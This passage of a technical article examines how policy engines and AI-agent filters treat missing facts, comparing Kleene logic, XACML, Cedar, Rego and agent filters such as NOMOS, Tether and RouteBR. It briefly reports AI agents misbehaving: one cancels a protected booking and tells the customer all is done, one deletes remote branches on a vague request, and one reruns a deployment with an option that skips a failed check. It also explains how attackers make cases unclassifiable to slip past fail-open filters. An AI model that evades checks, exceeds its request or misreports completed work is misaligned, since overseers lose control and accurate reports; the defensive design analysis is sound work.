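| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. If false is written as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, then AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts the value from 1.

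A single false input settles an AND and a single true input settles an OR, whatever the other input turns out to be. Applied to the email rule, the tables give these results:

| Situation | C | O | A | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled file, outside buyer, no approval | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| Unlabelled file, colleague, no approval | unknown | false | false | false |
| Unlabelled file, outside buyer, owner approved | unknown | true | true | false |
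| Confidential file, outside buyer, log offline | true | true | unknown | unknown |

In the first row, NOT A is true, so the rule becomes "unknown AND true AND true", which is unknown. In the second and third rows, a single false term makes the whole rule false. That term is O for the colleague and NOT A for the approved email.

The closed-world reading let the email in the first row through and blocked the one in the last row. Kleene's tables leave both undecided. The designer can then see which emails need a default and choose it deliberately, instead of letting the position of a NOT determine it.

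Under the closed-world reading, new information can reverse a verdict, as when adding a "Confidential" label to the price list changes "allow" to "block". Under Kleene's logic, a new fact can turn an unknown into a definite verdict but cannot reverse a definite one. Partly for this reason, *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) uses Kleene's logic to compare a data provider's terms of use with a request for the data.

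In their example, a Bavarian library offers its German-language manuscripts for non-commercial use within Europe, and a French archive requests access from France, in French, for scientific research. The location is compatible with the terms. The purpose is unknown, because the catalogue of purposes lists scientific research under research and development without classifying it as commercial or non-commercial. The language conflicts with the terms. Since all the conditions must hold, the request is incompatible with the offer whether or not the research is commercial.

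### Bochvar's and McCarthy's alternatives

The logician Dmitri Bochvar treated the third value as meaningless instead of undetermined, so any formula that contains it also takes that value. In his logic, the case of an unlabelled file addressed to a colleague is undecided because C is unknown, regardless of the other values. A fail-closed default would then stop staff from emailing each other unlabelled files. Mustafa and colleagues rejected this logic as too conservative. Bochvar's logic makes more sense if an unknown is a sign of corrupted data, since the other values may then be wrong too.

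The computer scientist John McCarthy modelled programs that evaluate a condition from left to right and stop as soon as they have an answer or reach an error. Aldini and colleagues note that many programming languages work this way, including Ada, Haskell and OCaml. The order of the terms then matters. If a missing label causes an error, "C AND O" fails for the email to a colleague because the program reads the label first. With "O AND C", the program checks the recipient first, returns false because the recipient is a colleague, and never reads the label. Two versions of a rule that look interchangeable may therefore give different verdicts in ordinary code, so it is better to put the most reliable checks first.

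### When every way of filling in the facts agrees

Kleene's tables sometimes return "unknown" when the missing fact makes no difference. Suppose the company adds a second requirement: a document that is not confidential may leave the company only if the press office has approved it (R). The rule becomes:

Block = (C AND O AND NOT A) OR (NOT C AND O AND NOT R)

The assistant again tries to send the unlabelled price list to the buyer, and neither the owner nor the press office has approved. Because C is unknown, both brackets and the result evaluate to unknown. But if the list is confidential, the owner's approval is missing, and if the list is not confidential, the press office's approval is missing. The rule blocks the email either way, so escalating the case to get the list labelled would waste someone's time.

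The tables don't capture this because they evaluate each bracket separately. This loses the information that both unknowns came from the same label and that exactly one of C and NOT C must be true.

The opposite case produces false blocks. For outside recipients, a company could state the same policy as a precondition:

Allow = (C AND A) OR (NOT C AND R)

If both the owner and the press office have approved, the email is permissible whatever the label should be. Kleene's tables still return "unknown" for this formula, so a fail-closed filter would block the email. The prohibition, which is equivalent in ordinary logic, gives a definite "do not block" because each of its brackets contains a false term. The result under Kleene's tables can therefore depend on how someone wrote the rule.

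A more thorough filter would evaluate the ordinary two-valued rule for every completion, meaning each way of replacing the unknowns with true or false. If all completions give the same verdict, the filter returns it. If two give different verdicts, the filter is undecided and can stop checking. Philosophers use the same idea, called supervaluation, to reason about vague words.

With *n* unknown predicates there are up to 2^*n* completions. Yu and colleagues' filter averages 3 microseconds per decision, so checking all of them would take about 3 milliseconds for ten unknowns, 3 seconds for twenty, and nearly an hour for thirty.

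Most rules need far fewer checks. If a predicate appears only plain or only negated, we know which of its values favours blocking. The filter can evaluate the rule once with all such unknowns set to favour blocking and once with them set to the opposite values. It needs to try combinations of values only for unknowns that appear in both forms, like C in the two-part rule. If there are none, as in the original email rule, Kleene's tables give the same answer as the full check.

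A rule-writer can also avoid the need for a search by adding a logically redundant clause. If the two-part rule also blocks when "O AND NOT A AND NOT R" holds, Kleene's tables give "block" for the unapproved price list. In a large rule, however, the number of clauses needed to cover every such case can grow very quickly.

Mustafa and colleagues rejected supervaluation because their automated provers would not have been guaranteed to finish when reasoning about all completions. This objection is weaker for a filter with a short list of yes-or-no predicates, where the search always ends and the only concern is how long it takes.

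The filter should exclude impossible completions, such as one in which a recipient is both a current employee and outside the company. Otherwise, it may find a disagreement that could never arise. If the email would be blocked whether or not the half-public draft counts as confidential, nobody has to rule on the word yet. But because the word has open texture, people may later respond to a new case by splitting it into two senses or coining another term. The eventual answer may then be neither "true" nor "false" as the rule now uses them, so the verdict could change even if all the existing completions agree on it.

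### "Unknown" as an ordinary value

Another option is to keep two-valued logic but let rules refer explicitly to "unknown". *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works this way. A language model first converts each proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's affiliation. It enters "unknown" where it cannot determine a value, and is instructed not to assume authorisation or consent without positive evidence.

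Each rule then tests whether a field's value is in a list or not in a list. One sample rule closely resembles the office assistant's: refuse if the sensitivity is "confidential" and the recipient is "external". The unlabelled price list's sensitivity is "unknown", not "confidential", so the rule does not apply. Here the result is the same as under the closed-world reading.

A negative test, by contrast, is true for "unknown" unless its list includes that value. A rule that refuses to send out anything "not in {public}" therefore stops the price list. A rule that allows anything "not in {confidential}" lets the price list through, and to prevent that, the author has to write "not in {confidential, unknown}".

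This makes the default for each field visible in the rule. A company could refuse when the sensitivity is unknown but ignore an unknown purpose, and an auditor could see both choices. But every rule author has to remember to make these choices. In VEPA, the author is another language model, which proposes new rules after people or other sources report mistakes. The model is prompted not to let missing information accidentally satisfy a negative condition. A separate program then checks that the rules are well formed and do not contradict each other, but an allow rule that omits "unknown" can pass both checks unless an existing refusal covers the same actions.

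Later examples may reveal some of these errors. A new rule takes effect only after at least 13 labelled examples support it, or about 32 if one contradicts it. An allow rule that keeps releasing unlabelled confidential files would accumulate contradicting examples and stop taking effect, but only if someone notices and reports the errors.

If no rule applies, VEPA's policy abstains and another component has to decide. This can happen because the rules do not address the action or because a key field is missing, so an abstention alone does not show that information was missing. By the final round of the tests, the rules decided roughly 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the benchmark. In one set of tests, Nguyen and colleagues passed the rest to a language model instructed to refuse anything unsafe or too ambiguous to justify allowing. They also measured how performance changed when they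 removed the rule-checking program, the evidence requirement or the search for better rules, but did not do this for the treatment of "unknown". Their results therefore do not show how many mistakes that treatment prevents or causes.

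## How policy engines turn an undetermined result into a verdict

A company's filter has many rules besides the one about confidential documents. One rule may permit an email, another may forbid it, and a third may be undetermined because a fact is missing. Kleene's logic gives a result for each rule, but the filter still has to combine those results into one verdict. Engineers call the software that does this a policy engine. Many policy engine designs come from access control, which governs who may open which file.

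### XACML's decision values

XACML 3.0 (the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a 2013 standard from the industry consortium OASIS, defines how to combine rules' results, including undetermined ones. Its successor, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), was still a committee draft in February 2026.

Each XACML rule has a condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the condition is false, or the rule does not cover this kind of request, the rule returns NotApplicable. If the engine cannot evaluate the rule, the result is Indeterminate{P} or Indeterminate{D}, depending on whether the rule might have permitted or denied the request. A group of rules that could have produced either effect returns Indeterminate{DP}.

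Whether a missing label produces Indeterminate depends on MustBePresent, a setting on every reference to an attribute. If it is true, a missing attribute gives Indeterminate. If it is false, which OASIS describes as the default, the engine receives an empty set of values. Matching an empty set against "Confidential" gives false, so the prohibition returns NotApplicable, as it would for a file labelled "Public". The default setting therefore restores the closed-world reading before the engine combines any results.

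### One email under four algorithms

Suppose the company adds a rule that permits staff to email documents to registered customers. It keeps the prohibition on sending confidential documents outside without the owner's approval, and sets MustBePresent to true for the label. The assistant again tries to send the unlabelled price list to the buyer, a registered customer, without the owner's approval. The permission returns Permit and the prohibition returns Indeterminate{D}.

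XACML offers several algorithms for combining these results. The table applies four of them to this email and to three variations:

| Situation | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, registered customer | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Labelled "Confidential", registered customer | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
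| No label, unregistered buyer | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} | Deny | Permit |
| Labelled "Public", unregistered buyer | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

The deny-overrides algorithm first checks for a Deny and finds none. It then finds an Indeterminate{D} alongside a Permit. It returns Indeterminate{DP} because the email would be forbidden if the price list were confidential and permitted otherwise.

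The other three algorithms all allow the email with the unlabelled price list. Under permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit, a Permit overrides any Deny, so the email would go out even if the file were labelled "Confidential". The missing label makes no difference, and neither algorithm suits a company that wants its prohibition to take precedence. Permit-unless-deny would block the labelled file. It allows the unlabelled one only because nobody has established that the prohibition applies, so it is fail-open.

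The letters let deny-overrides reach a verdict more often. Suppose the label is "Public", but the company also has a rule that permits emails to business partners, and the register of partners is offline. The customer rule returns Permit and the partner rule returns Indeterminate{P}. Deny-overrides returns Permit, because the partner rule could at most have added a second Permit. With a plain "Indeterminate", the engine could not distinguish this harmless gap from the missing label.

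Earlier versions of XACML did not record whether an Indeterminate result could have been a Permit, a Deny, or either. When they combined whole policies under deny-overrides, any Indeterminate became a Deny, even if it came from a policy that could only have permitted the action. In 2008, a participant on the OASIS committee's mailing list pointed out that a policy containing only Deny rules cannot produce a Permit, so an engine could track which effects remained possible, as version 3.0 does.

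The engine still evaluates each rule separately, so it can miss connections between rules, as Kleene's tables can. If the company writes the owner-approval and press-office-approval requirements as separate prohibitions, both return Indeterminate{D} for the unlabelled, unapproved price list. Deny-overrides then leaves the email undetermined, even though one of the prohibitions must apply.

### From Indeterminate to an action

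When the result is Indeterminate, the component that enforces decisions determines whether the email is sent. XACML separates this component from the one that makes decisions, and it has its own default. A deny-biased enforcing component allows an action only on a Permit, while a permit-biased one blocks an action only on a Deny. A company could therefore choose deny-overrides and still send out the price list because its enforcing component is permit-biased. OASIS also defines a "base" version, whose behaviour is undefined for both Indeterminate and NotApplicable.

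Read literally, the specification can even require a permit-biased component to allow an action after a clear Deny. When a Deny comes with an obligation, such as notifying the security team, the component must deny access only if it can interpret the obligation and carry it out. Otherwise, it must permit access. For example, if the notification service is down, the component must let a forbidden email go out.

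A designer can make the engine itself return a definite verdict by nesting one combining algorithm inside another. The inner policy holds the email rules and uses deny-overrides, so the prohibition overrides the permission. The outer policy uses deny-unless-permit. For the unlabelled price list, the inner policy returns Indeterminate{DP}, so the outer policy finds no Permit and returns Deny. Deny-unless-permit is fail-closed in this position, and OASIS describes it as particularly useful at the top level because it always gives a definite answer.

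### Cedar skips a rule that raises an error

Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon, has no undetermined verdict. The result is Allow if at least one "permit" policy is satisfied and no "forbid" policy is satisfied. Otherwise, the result is Deny. The engine skips any policy that raises an error, and a comment in Cedar's source code states that the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist".

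Skipping a forbid policy can let an action through, whereas skipping a permit policy can only restrict access. In an example from the documentation, Jane asks to view Kevin's photo. One policy permits her to do anything with it, and another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag, so the engine returns Deny. If the photo's record had no list of tags, evaluating the forbid policy would raise an error and the engine would skip it. The permit policy would still be satisfied, so Jane could see the photo. The default denial would not prevent this, because it applies only when no permit policy is satisfied.

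Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy raised an error. They rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse everything when someone added a faulty 101st. This is a good argument against blocking on every error, but a narrower rule could block a request only when a forbid policy that covers it raises an error. The engine could apply this rule because it checks whether a policy covers the user, action and resource before reading the policy's conditions, and that check cannot raise an error. A faulty prohibition on emailing documents would then stop only emails, though one that covers every request would still stop everything.

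An application can add this rule itself, because the engine returns a list of the policies that raised errors. The cloud-engineering blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an Allow if there were any errors.

### What validation prevents

Developers can catch many errors before a system goes live by checking policies against a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and other data along with their attributes. Examples in Cedar's validation documentation include writing "Uzer" for "User", reading an attribute that the schema does not define, and comparing a string with a number.

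The schema can also mark an attribute as optional. Validation then rejects a policy that reads the attribute without first testing whether it is present. This prevents the error in Jane's case, but the author still has to decide what a missing attribute means, and either of these versions would pass:

- Forbid the email when the label is present and is "Confidential".
- Forbid the email unless the label is present and is "Public".

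If the label is missing, the "when" version does not apply and a permit policy can release the file, while the "unless" version blocks it. One Cloud Please uses the stricter "unless" form in its example, forbidding every action unless the request is marked as having come through the administrators' network. So validation can ensure that the test runs without an error, but it does not determine the default.

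Validation also does not prevent every error. A calculation can still overflow, and an application can supply data that does not match the schema unless it also checks that data.

### Undefined values in Rego

Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, treats a missing value as "undefined" instead of raising an error. If any expression in a rule's body is undefined, the rule does not apply. A rule that prohibits an action when a file's label equals "Confidential" therefore has no effect on an unlabelled file.

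Negation is less predictable because Rego has two ways to express it. Suppose a rule allows an email if the file is not confidential, and the policy otherwise defaults to refusing. The author could write either of these conditions:

| Condition in the "allow" rule | Label is "Public" | Label is "Confidential" | Label is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `label != "Confidential"` | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
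| `not label == "Confidential"` | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

A comparison with `!=` is undefined if either value is missing, so the rule does not apply. `not` is true whenever the expression after it is false or undefined. If the label is missing, `label == "Confidential"` is undefined, so `not label == "Confidential"` is true and the email goes out. The default of refusing has no effect because the rule has already produced a result.

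A tester who tries only labelled files would see no difference between the two. The same problem can arise when a function fails, for example because it receives a malformed date. By default, Rego treats the failure as undefined, so a `not` in front of the function call evaluates to true.

### Defaults in filters for AI agents

Filters for AI agents face the same choices. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a filter that checks each proposed action against rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. If the rules derive "Deny", FORGE blocks the action, even if they also derive "Allow". If they derive only "Allow", it permits the action. If they derive neither, it applies the default chosen by whoever deployed the filter.

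FORGE uses Datalog, which treats a fact as false if it is neither recorded nor derivable (the closed-world reading), so FORGE has nothing like Indeterminate. One sample rule denies an external message if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. If nobody has recorded that a price list is sensitive, the rule doesn't deny a message containing it. A deny default would then stop the message only if no other rule allows it, so a rule allowing all messages to registered customers would let the price list go out to them. Another sample rule is fail-closed because it denies a protected call if there is no record of approval.

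Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees apply only if the facts accurately describe events. A rule-writer could make the filter rely less on complete records by requiring a positive fact before a message leaves, as in the office assistant's precondition.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for monitoring agents that run shell commands. Each rule covers one type of action, such as uploading a file, and returns "allow" if its condition holds and "deny" if it does not. The written default matters less than it appears, because it applies only to actions that no rule covers. The benchmark policy ends with "default allow", but an upload still has to pass the upload rule.

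Another default, for unlabelled files, has more influence. In the main example, a company's inventory is labelled "Sensitive" and every other file starts as "Public". A second sensitive file that nobody had labelled would therefore count as public, and the upload rule would allow it to be uploaded. This default is set in the labelling, so someone who read only the rules would miss it.

Tether is stricter when it cannot determine what a command did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having passed to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This can cause false blocks but avoids missing a transfer.

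RouteBR (Cao, Mao and colleagues, *Route Before Response*, 2026) makes its default an explicit rule. It is designed to direct customers' requests at a financial institution to one of five services. A language model proposes a service and the object of the request, such as a particular investment fund. Ordinary code then checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. The final rule has no condition, so it matches anything the earlier rules did not, and it returns ALLOW. If the list lacks such a rule and nothing else matches, the engine raises an error.

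The paper's title calls this routing "fail-closed", which is accurate for other parts of the system. If the model's proposal is still invalid after one attempt to repair its format, RouteBR does not send the request to any service. If the request needs an object and the model could not identify one, RouteBR asks for clarification. Some rules also cover uncertainty directly, with conditions such as "identity not verified" and "scope unclear". But the published formula selects the first rule whose condition is true. If the record had no value for whether the customer's identity was verified, the formula would apparently skip the "identity not verified" rule and could reach ALLOW, unless other code handled the missing value first.

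### No matching rule and no usable answer

NotApplicable and Indeterminate call for different remedies. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the action, either because the company has no objection to it or because the rule-writers forgot about it, so someone may need to write a rule. Indeterminate means that a rule covers the action but the engine cannot evaluate it, so someone needs to find the missing fact. If that rule is a prohibition, its existence is some evidence that the action could be harmful. A company may therefore reasonably want to allow actions that no rule covers but block those with an undetermined prohibition, which it cannot do if both results share a single default.

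A default denial can also mislead the people who maintain the rules. Suppose the assistant tries to email the unlabelled price list to an unregistered buyer under Cedar. The forbid policy raises an error, no permit policy applies, and the result is Deny. An employee who sees only "denied by default" might conclude that a permission is missing and register the buyer as a customer. The next attempt succeeds because only the default had blocked the email, and the forbid policy still fails on the missing label.

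In Ash, a framework for web applications, one function treats a policy as "unknown" if none of its checks is decisive. A check can be indecisive because its condition is false or because the fact it needs is missing, and both produce the same result. Callers who need a yes or no should treat "unknown" as forbidden.

The distinction matters even more when several engines share a decision. PERMIS, an access-control engine from the University of Kent, originally returned Deny for any query it could not answer, because its designers assumed that no application would also consult another engine. That assumption later failed, so they concluded that PERMIS should also be able to return NotApplicable and Indeterminate. Suppose a company has one engine for emails and another for calendar events, and a Deny from either blocks the action. If the email engine returns Deny for everything other than emails,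 nobody can schedule a meeting.

### Recording rules that nobody evaluated

Whatever the filter does with an undetermined action, its log needs a separate state for a rule it could not evaluate. Otherwise the log must record the rule as satisfied or violated, and any compliance rate calculated from it will be wrong.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) scores each step an agent takes by the share of its hard constraints that evaluate to true. A hard constraint is one whose violation breaches the agent's contract. A step complies if it has no hard violations, which the paper equates with a score of 1. These two tests agree only if every constraint evaluates to true or false. Suppose nine of an agent's ten hard constraints are true and one cannot be evaluated. There is no known violation, but the score is 0.9. A program that counts violations would log the step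 as compliant, while one that calculates the share would log a breach. With an "unevaluated" state, the log can record nine constraints as satisfied, none as violated and one as unevaluated.

Counting unevaluated cases as compliant inflates the results. Suppose the company tests its confidentiality rule by recording verdicts for 1,000 emails without blocking any. The filter can evaluate the rule for 700 emails and finds 7 violations. The other 300 have unlabelled attachments. We can calculate the compliance rate in several ways:

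| Treatment of the 300 unevaluated emails | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Count all as compliant | 99.3% |
| Leave them out | 99.0% |
| Assume that 10% are violations | 96.3% |
| Count all as violations | 69.3% |

The log shows only that the compliance rate is between 69.3% and 99.3%. Leaving out the unevaluated emails assumes that they resemble the others, which is doubtful if people tend to forget labels on drafts and other sensitive work in progress. Counting them as compliant can raise the reported rate when the filter evaluates fewer emails. For example, if the label store broke down and the filter could evaluate only 100 emails, one of which was a violation, the reported rate would rise to 99.9%.

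The error grows over longer tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues judge an agent by the probability that it satisfies every hard constraint throughout a session. If violations were independent, an agent that complies on 99.3% of emails would have about an 87% chance of completing a 20-email session without a violation, compared with about 47% for an agent that complies on 96.3%.

The assumption that agents fail independently is doubtful. In an experiment with 18,000 two-agent tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Missing evidence could produce a similar pattern, because a broken label store would affect every agent that relies on it.

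Published results for filters also depend on how researchers treat cases that a filter could not assess. Sistla and colleagues report that Tether blocked 100% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They exclude, for example, runs with database queries or background programs that Tether could not follow, although Sistla and colleagues note that a policy can detect and block such interactions. Cao and colleagues keep every failed case in the total. If the model's output is malformed and RouteBR refuses a legitimate request, they count the refusal as a false block. Their log records the first check that failed, so an engineer can tell a malformed output from an unknown object.

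Cedar's response allows similar distinctions because it lists the policies that determined the verdict separately from those that raised errors. A Deny with no determining policies and no errors means that no policy was satisfied, while an Allow warrants review if a forbid policy raised an error. XACML omits the D, P or DP label on an Indeterminate result from its final response, so keeping that label requires logging the results of individual rules. When the engine returns Indeterminate, it may name the missing attribute, but OASIS also allows it to withhold the name for security reasons.

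## Denying by default, and when refusal does harm

If a filter cannot tell whether the price list is confidential, the simplest response is to keep it inside the company. Security engineers have recommended this default for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless it has identified a reason to grant it. They trace the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

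"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives two practical arguments for denying access by default. First, nobody will have thought properly about every file in a large system, and it is safer to refuse access to the neglected ones. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person will soon complain. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to complain.

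### Which mistakes people notice

Evidence from AI agents supports the claim that mistaken permissions go unnoticed. Reddy and colleagues first ran an agent built on the small model gpt-4o-mini in the simulated airline without their gates. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent could cancel a booking that the airline's policy protected and then tell the customer that everything was done, and an operator reading the transcript would have seen an ordinary conversation.

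The claim that people quickly notice mistaken refusals is weaker. It holds only if the person refused knows the refusal is wrong and can tell someone who will fix it. An employee locked out of her own file meets both conditions, but an airline's customer may not know the airline's rules well enough to object.

NOMOS, the system that compiles written policies into rules, produced an error of this kind. Under the airline's policy, passengers cannot modify basic economy flights, but they can change cabin. One tool handles both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocked every basic economy call to it, including permissible cabin upgrades. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules with a set they had written by hand, which matched all 228 refusals in the airline test, partly because it contained the same mistake. The researchers found the false blocks only after a second language model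 reviewed individual refusals against the full policy and they checked its objections against the transcripts.

A designer may therefore have to search for false blocks instead of waiting for complaints. Yu and colleagues do this before deployment by replaying conversations recorded without a filter and counting how many calls in successful conversations each rule would have refused. In a test with a telephone company's policy, the agent was supposed to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The replay showed that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 such requests.

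This method finds rules that are badly wrong more easily than rules that are slightly wrong. It flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations, and the cabin rule refused a smaller share.

### When an attacker can cause the doubt

An attacker can also get an action past a fail-open filter by preventing the filter from classifying it, without having to make the action look permissible. An insider who wants to send the price list to a competitor could remove its label or put the list in an encrypted archive that the classifier cannot open.

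Web browsers are a well-documented example. A secure site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by contacting the authority's server while connecting to the site. If the server didn't respond, the browser was still working normally and lacked only the certificate's revocation status. It connected anyway, which engineers call "soft-fail".

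ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why soft-fail offers little protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can generally also block the request to the certificate authority. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. The check might get an answer 99% of the time, but that figure comes almost entirely from connections that nobody is attacking. During an attack, the attacker can push the success rate close to zero.

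The alternative is "hard-fail", which refuses the connection unless the authority confirms that the certificate is still good. Langley gave two reasons why browsers had avoided it. Hotels and airports often make users sign in on a secure page before they can reach the rest of the internet, including the authority's server, so a hard-fail browser could not open the sign-in page. And if an authority's server went down, every site that relied on it would become unreachable. When Google's status server failed, agwa.name's *google ocsp is down* pointed out that some devices, possibly including printers and games consoles, would inevitably reject connections.

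An attacker can exploit hard-fail too, by flooding the authority's server with traffic until it stops answering. Saltzer and Schroeder list preventing authorised people from using a system as a security violation, alongside stealing or altering information. If outsiders can make a case unclassifiable, they can get through a fail-open filter or use a fail-closed one to stop other people's work. Stopping work is clearly the smaller harm for the price list, but it may not be for a browser that someone needs in an emergency.

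Google stopped having Chrome check for revoked certificates during the connection and instead sent it a list of them in advance, through its normal update system. An attacker would have to block the victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of just during the attack. The change also removed a delay that averaged nearly a second for successful checks, and it stopped certificate authorities from learning which sites people visited.

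But the list covered only a small share of revocations. *Revocation still doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2014) describes a quick search that found 4.2 million of them, which would have taken 39 MB to store. Langley estimated that a complete list would hold about 35 million within five years, or roughly 300 MB, and he doubted that this was a good use of phones' storage and bandwidth. He had hoped that authorities would mark the revocations that mattered, such as those after a theft, so that Chrome could leave out the administrative ones, but they mostly had not. Chrome therefore applied the closed-world reading again, accepting many revoked certificates because they were missing from its list.

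Better compression has since changed the trade-off. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that stores revocation data on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop Firefox users in version 137. According to Mozilla, it covers every revocation with about 300 KB of updates a day, whereas similar systems in other browsers can store only a small fraction of revocations. Certificate authorities no longer have to offer the online check that earlier versions of Firefox used.

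Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* aims for hard-fail wherever possible. Hard-fail is much more practical when the browser already has the revocation data. A list that is up to 12 hours old leaves only a small gap, because it can miss only the latest revocations, but an attacker with a freshly stolen key could still exploit that gap.

### Retrying a refused action and undoing a permitted one

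A strong reason to deny when in doubt is that a false block often causes only a delay, while a false allowance can be permanent. If the filter wrongly blocks the price list, the owner can label it and the assistant can send it an hour later. But once the assistant has sent the list to the buyer, nobody can make the buyer forget it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from software development. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code for a programmer. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides whether to allow many of the actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent found branches on the remote server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is supposed to block this because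 the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Auto mode denies by default when an action is consequential and the user hasn't clearly asked for it. Its classifier is told to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But the agent can edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, since the programmer can easily review and reverse those edits in the version history.

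Anyone arguing from reversibility must also consider whether the refusal can be undone. Suppose the buyer is collecting bids until noon and the owner of the price list is on a plane until three. Sending the list after noon would be useless, so a false block is as final as a false allowance. Protecting a confidential price list may still be worth missing the deadline, but the company is then comparing two permanent losses.

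### What the machine does after a refusal

The harm a block does depends heavily on what the agent learns about it. The worst option is silent suppression, where the filter drops the email without telling the agent. The agent may then tell the employee that the price list is on its way. A mistaken block becomes as hard to notice as a mistaken permission, which removes the main advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for refusals.

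The filter can instead return an error with a reason. NOMOS returns the rule and the quoted policy sentence behind it, so an agent that didn't ask for confirmation can go back and ask. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built also return a structured reason, and the agent can then replan, or look for another way to do the task.

Blocking an action sometimes leads the agent to the right one. In tasks where at least one gate blocked something, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% without gates to 33.1% with them. Two thirds of the attempts still failed, so a block often prevented a wrong action without leading to the right one. In the airline test of NOMOS, the filter's refusals cut the number of changes that went through from 353 to 116. The agent's single-attempt success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though a difference of that size could be chance.

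The benchmark's scoring helps explain why so many refusals did no visible damage. A task in these tests fails if the database ends up wrong, so a forbidden change usually ruins the attempt anyway, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. Refusals do much more harm when the task needs the blocked action, as in the Slack tests, where NOMOS blocked posts to channels that the user had not named.

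Replanning is also risky because an agent can treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. A detailed error message can help an agent evade a check in this way, just as it can help the agent make a legitimate correction.

In RouteBR, the system that directs financial customers' requests, a language model ranks up to three services for each request, but Cao and colleagues let the controller use only the first. If a customer asks for a protected operation without the necessary permission, the controller refuses instead of replanning with the second choice. This prevents customers from using a lower-ranked service to get around the rules, but it sometimes means refusing a customer whom that service could properly have helped.

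Auto mode lets the agent replan after a denial, within limits. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent's tool call returns the denial, the reason, and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After 3 consecutive denials, or 20 in total in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the software ends the process.

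Anthropic argues that this makes false blocks tolerable. A mistaken denial usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session, because the agent "usually finds an alternative path". The company does not report how often that happens. The limit of three denials in a row catches an agent that may be stuck or pushing repeatedly at the same boundary. The limit of 20 in total catches an agent that takes harmless actions between blocked ones, though it could make 19 blocked attempts before being stopped.

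Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate 20 false blocks. But false blocks probably come in clusters. If the classifier wrongly blocks a step the task requires, the agent may try three versions of it in a row and reach the first limit within a minute.

### Refusals that block their own remedy

An error message doesn't help if the filter also blocks whatever would fix the problem. Under NOMOS's early login rule for the online shop, an agent could learn that the customer had to log in first, but could not then use the two lookup tools that log customers in. A hard-fail browser blocks the hotel sign-in page in the same way, because it cannot check the page's certificate until the user has signed in.

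Language models often draft unworkable rules. Yu and colleagues compiled a fixed set of candidate rules with all of NOMOS's checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not function. Some were deadlocks like the login rule, while others tested an argument that the tool didn't have.

A more capable model had the same problem. It drafted a rule that required customers to log in before the agent could use any of the 14 airline tools, although the simulated airline had no way to log in. This rule would have made the filter refuse every call, but a check that NOMOS runs when it loads the rules removed it.

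Those checks cover one rule at a time. To test the whole set, a designer could start with no established facts and list the tools that the rules permit. The designer would then add every fact that those tools or the user could establish, list the permitted tools again, and repeat until the list stops growing. The agent can never use a tool that is still blocked at that point. With the shop's original login rule, the list would start empty and stay empty. This test assumes that every lookup succeeds, so it would not reveal a deadlock that appears only when a database is offline.

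### Perfect safety with no service

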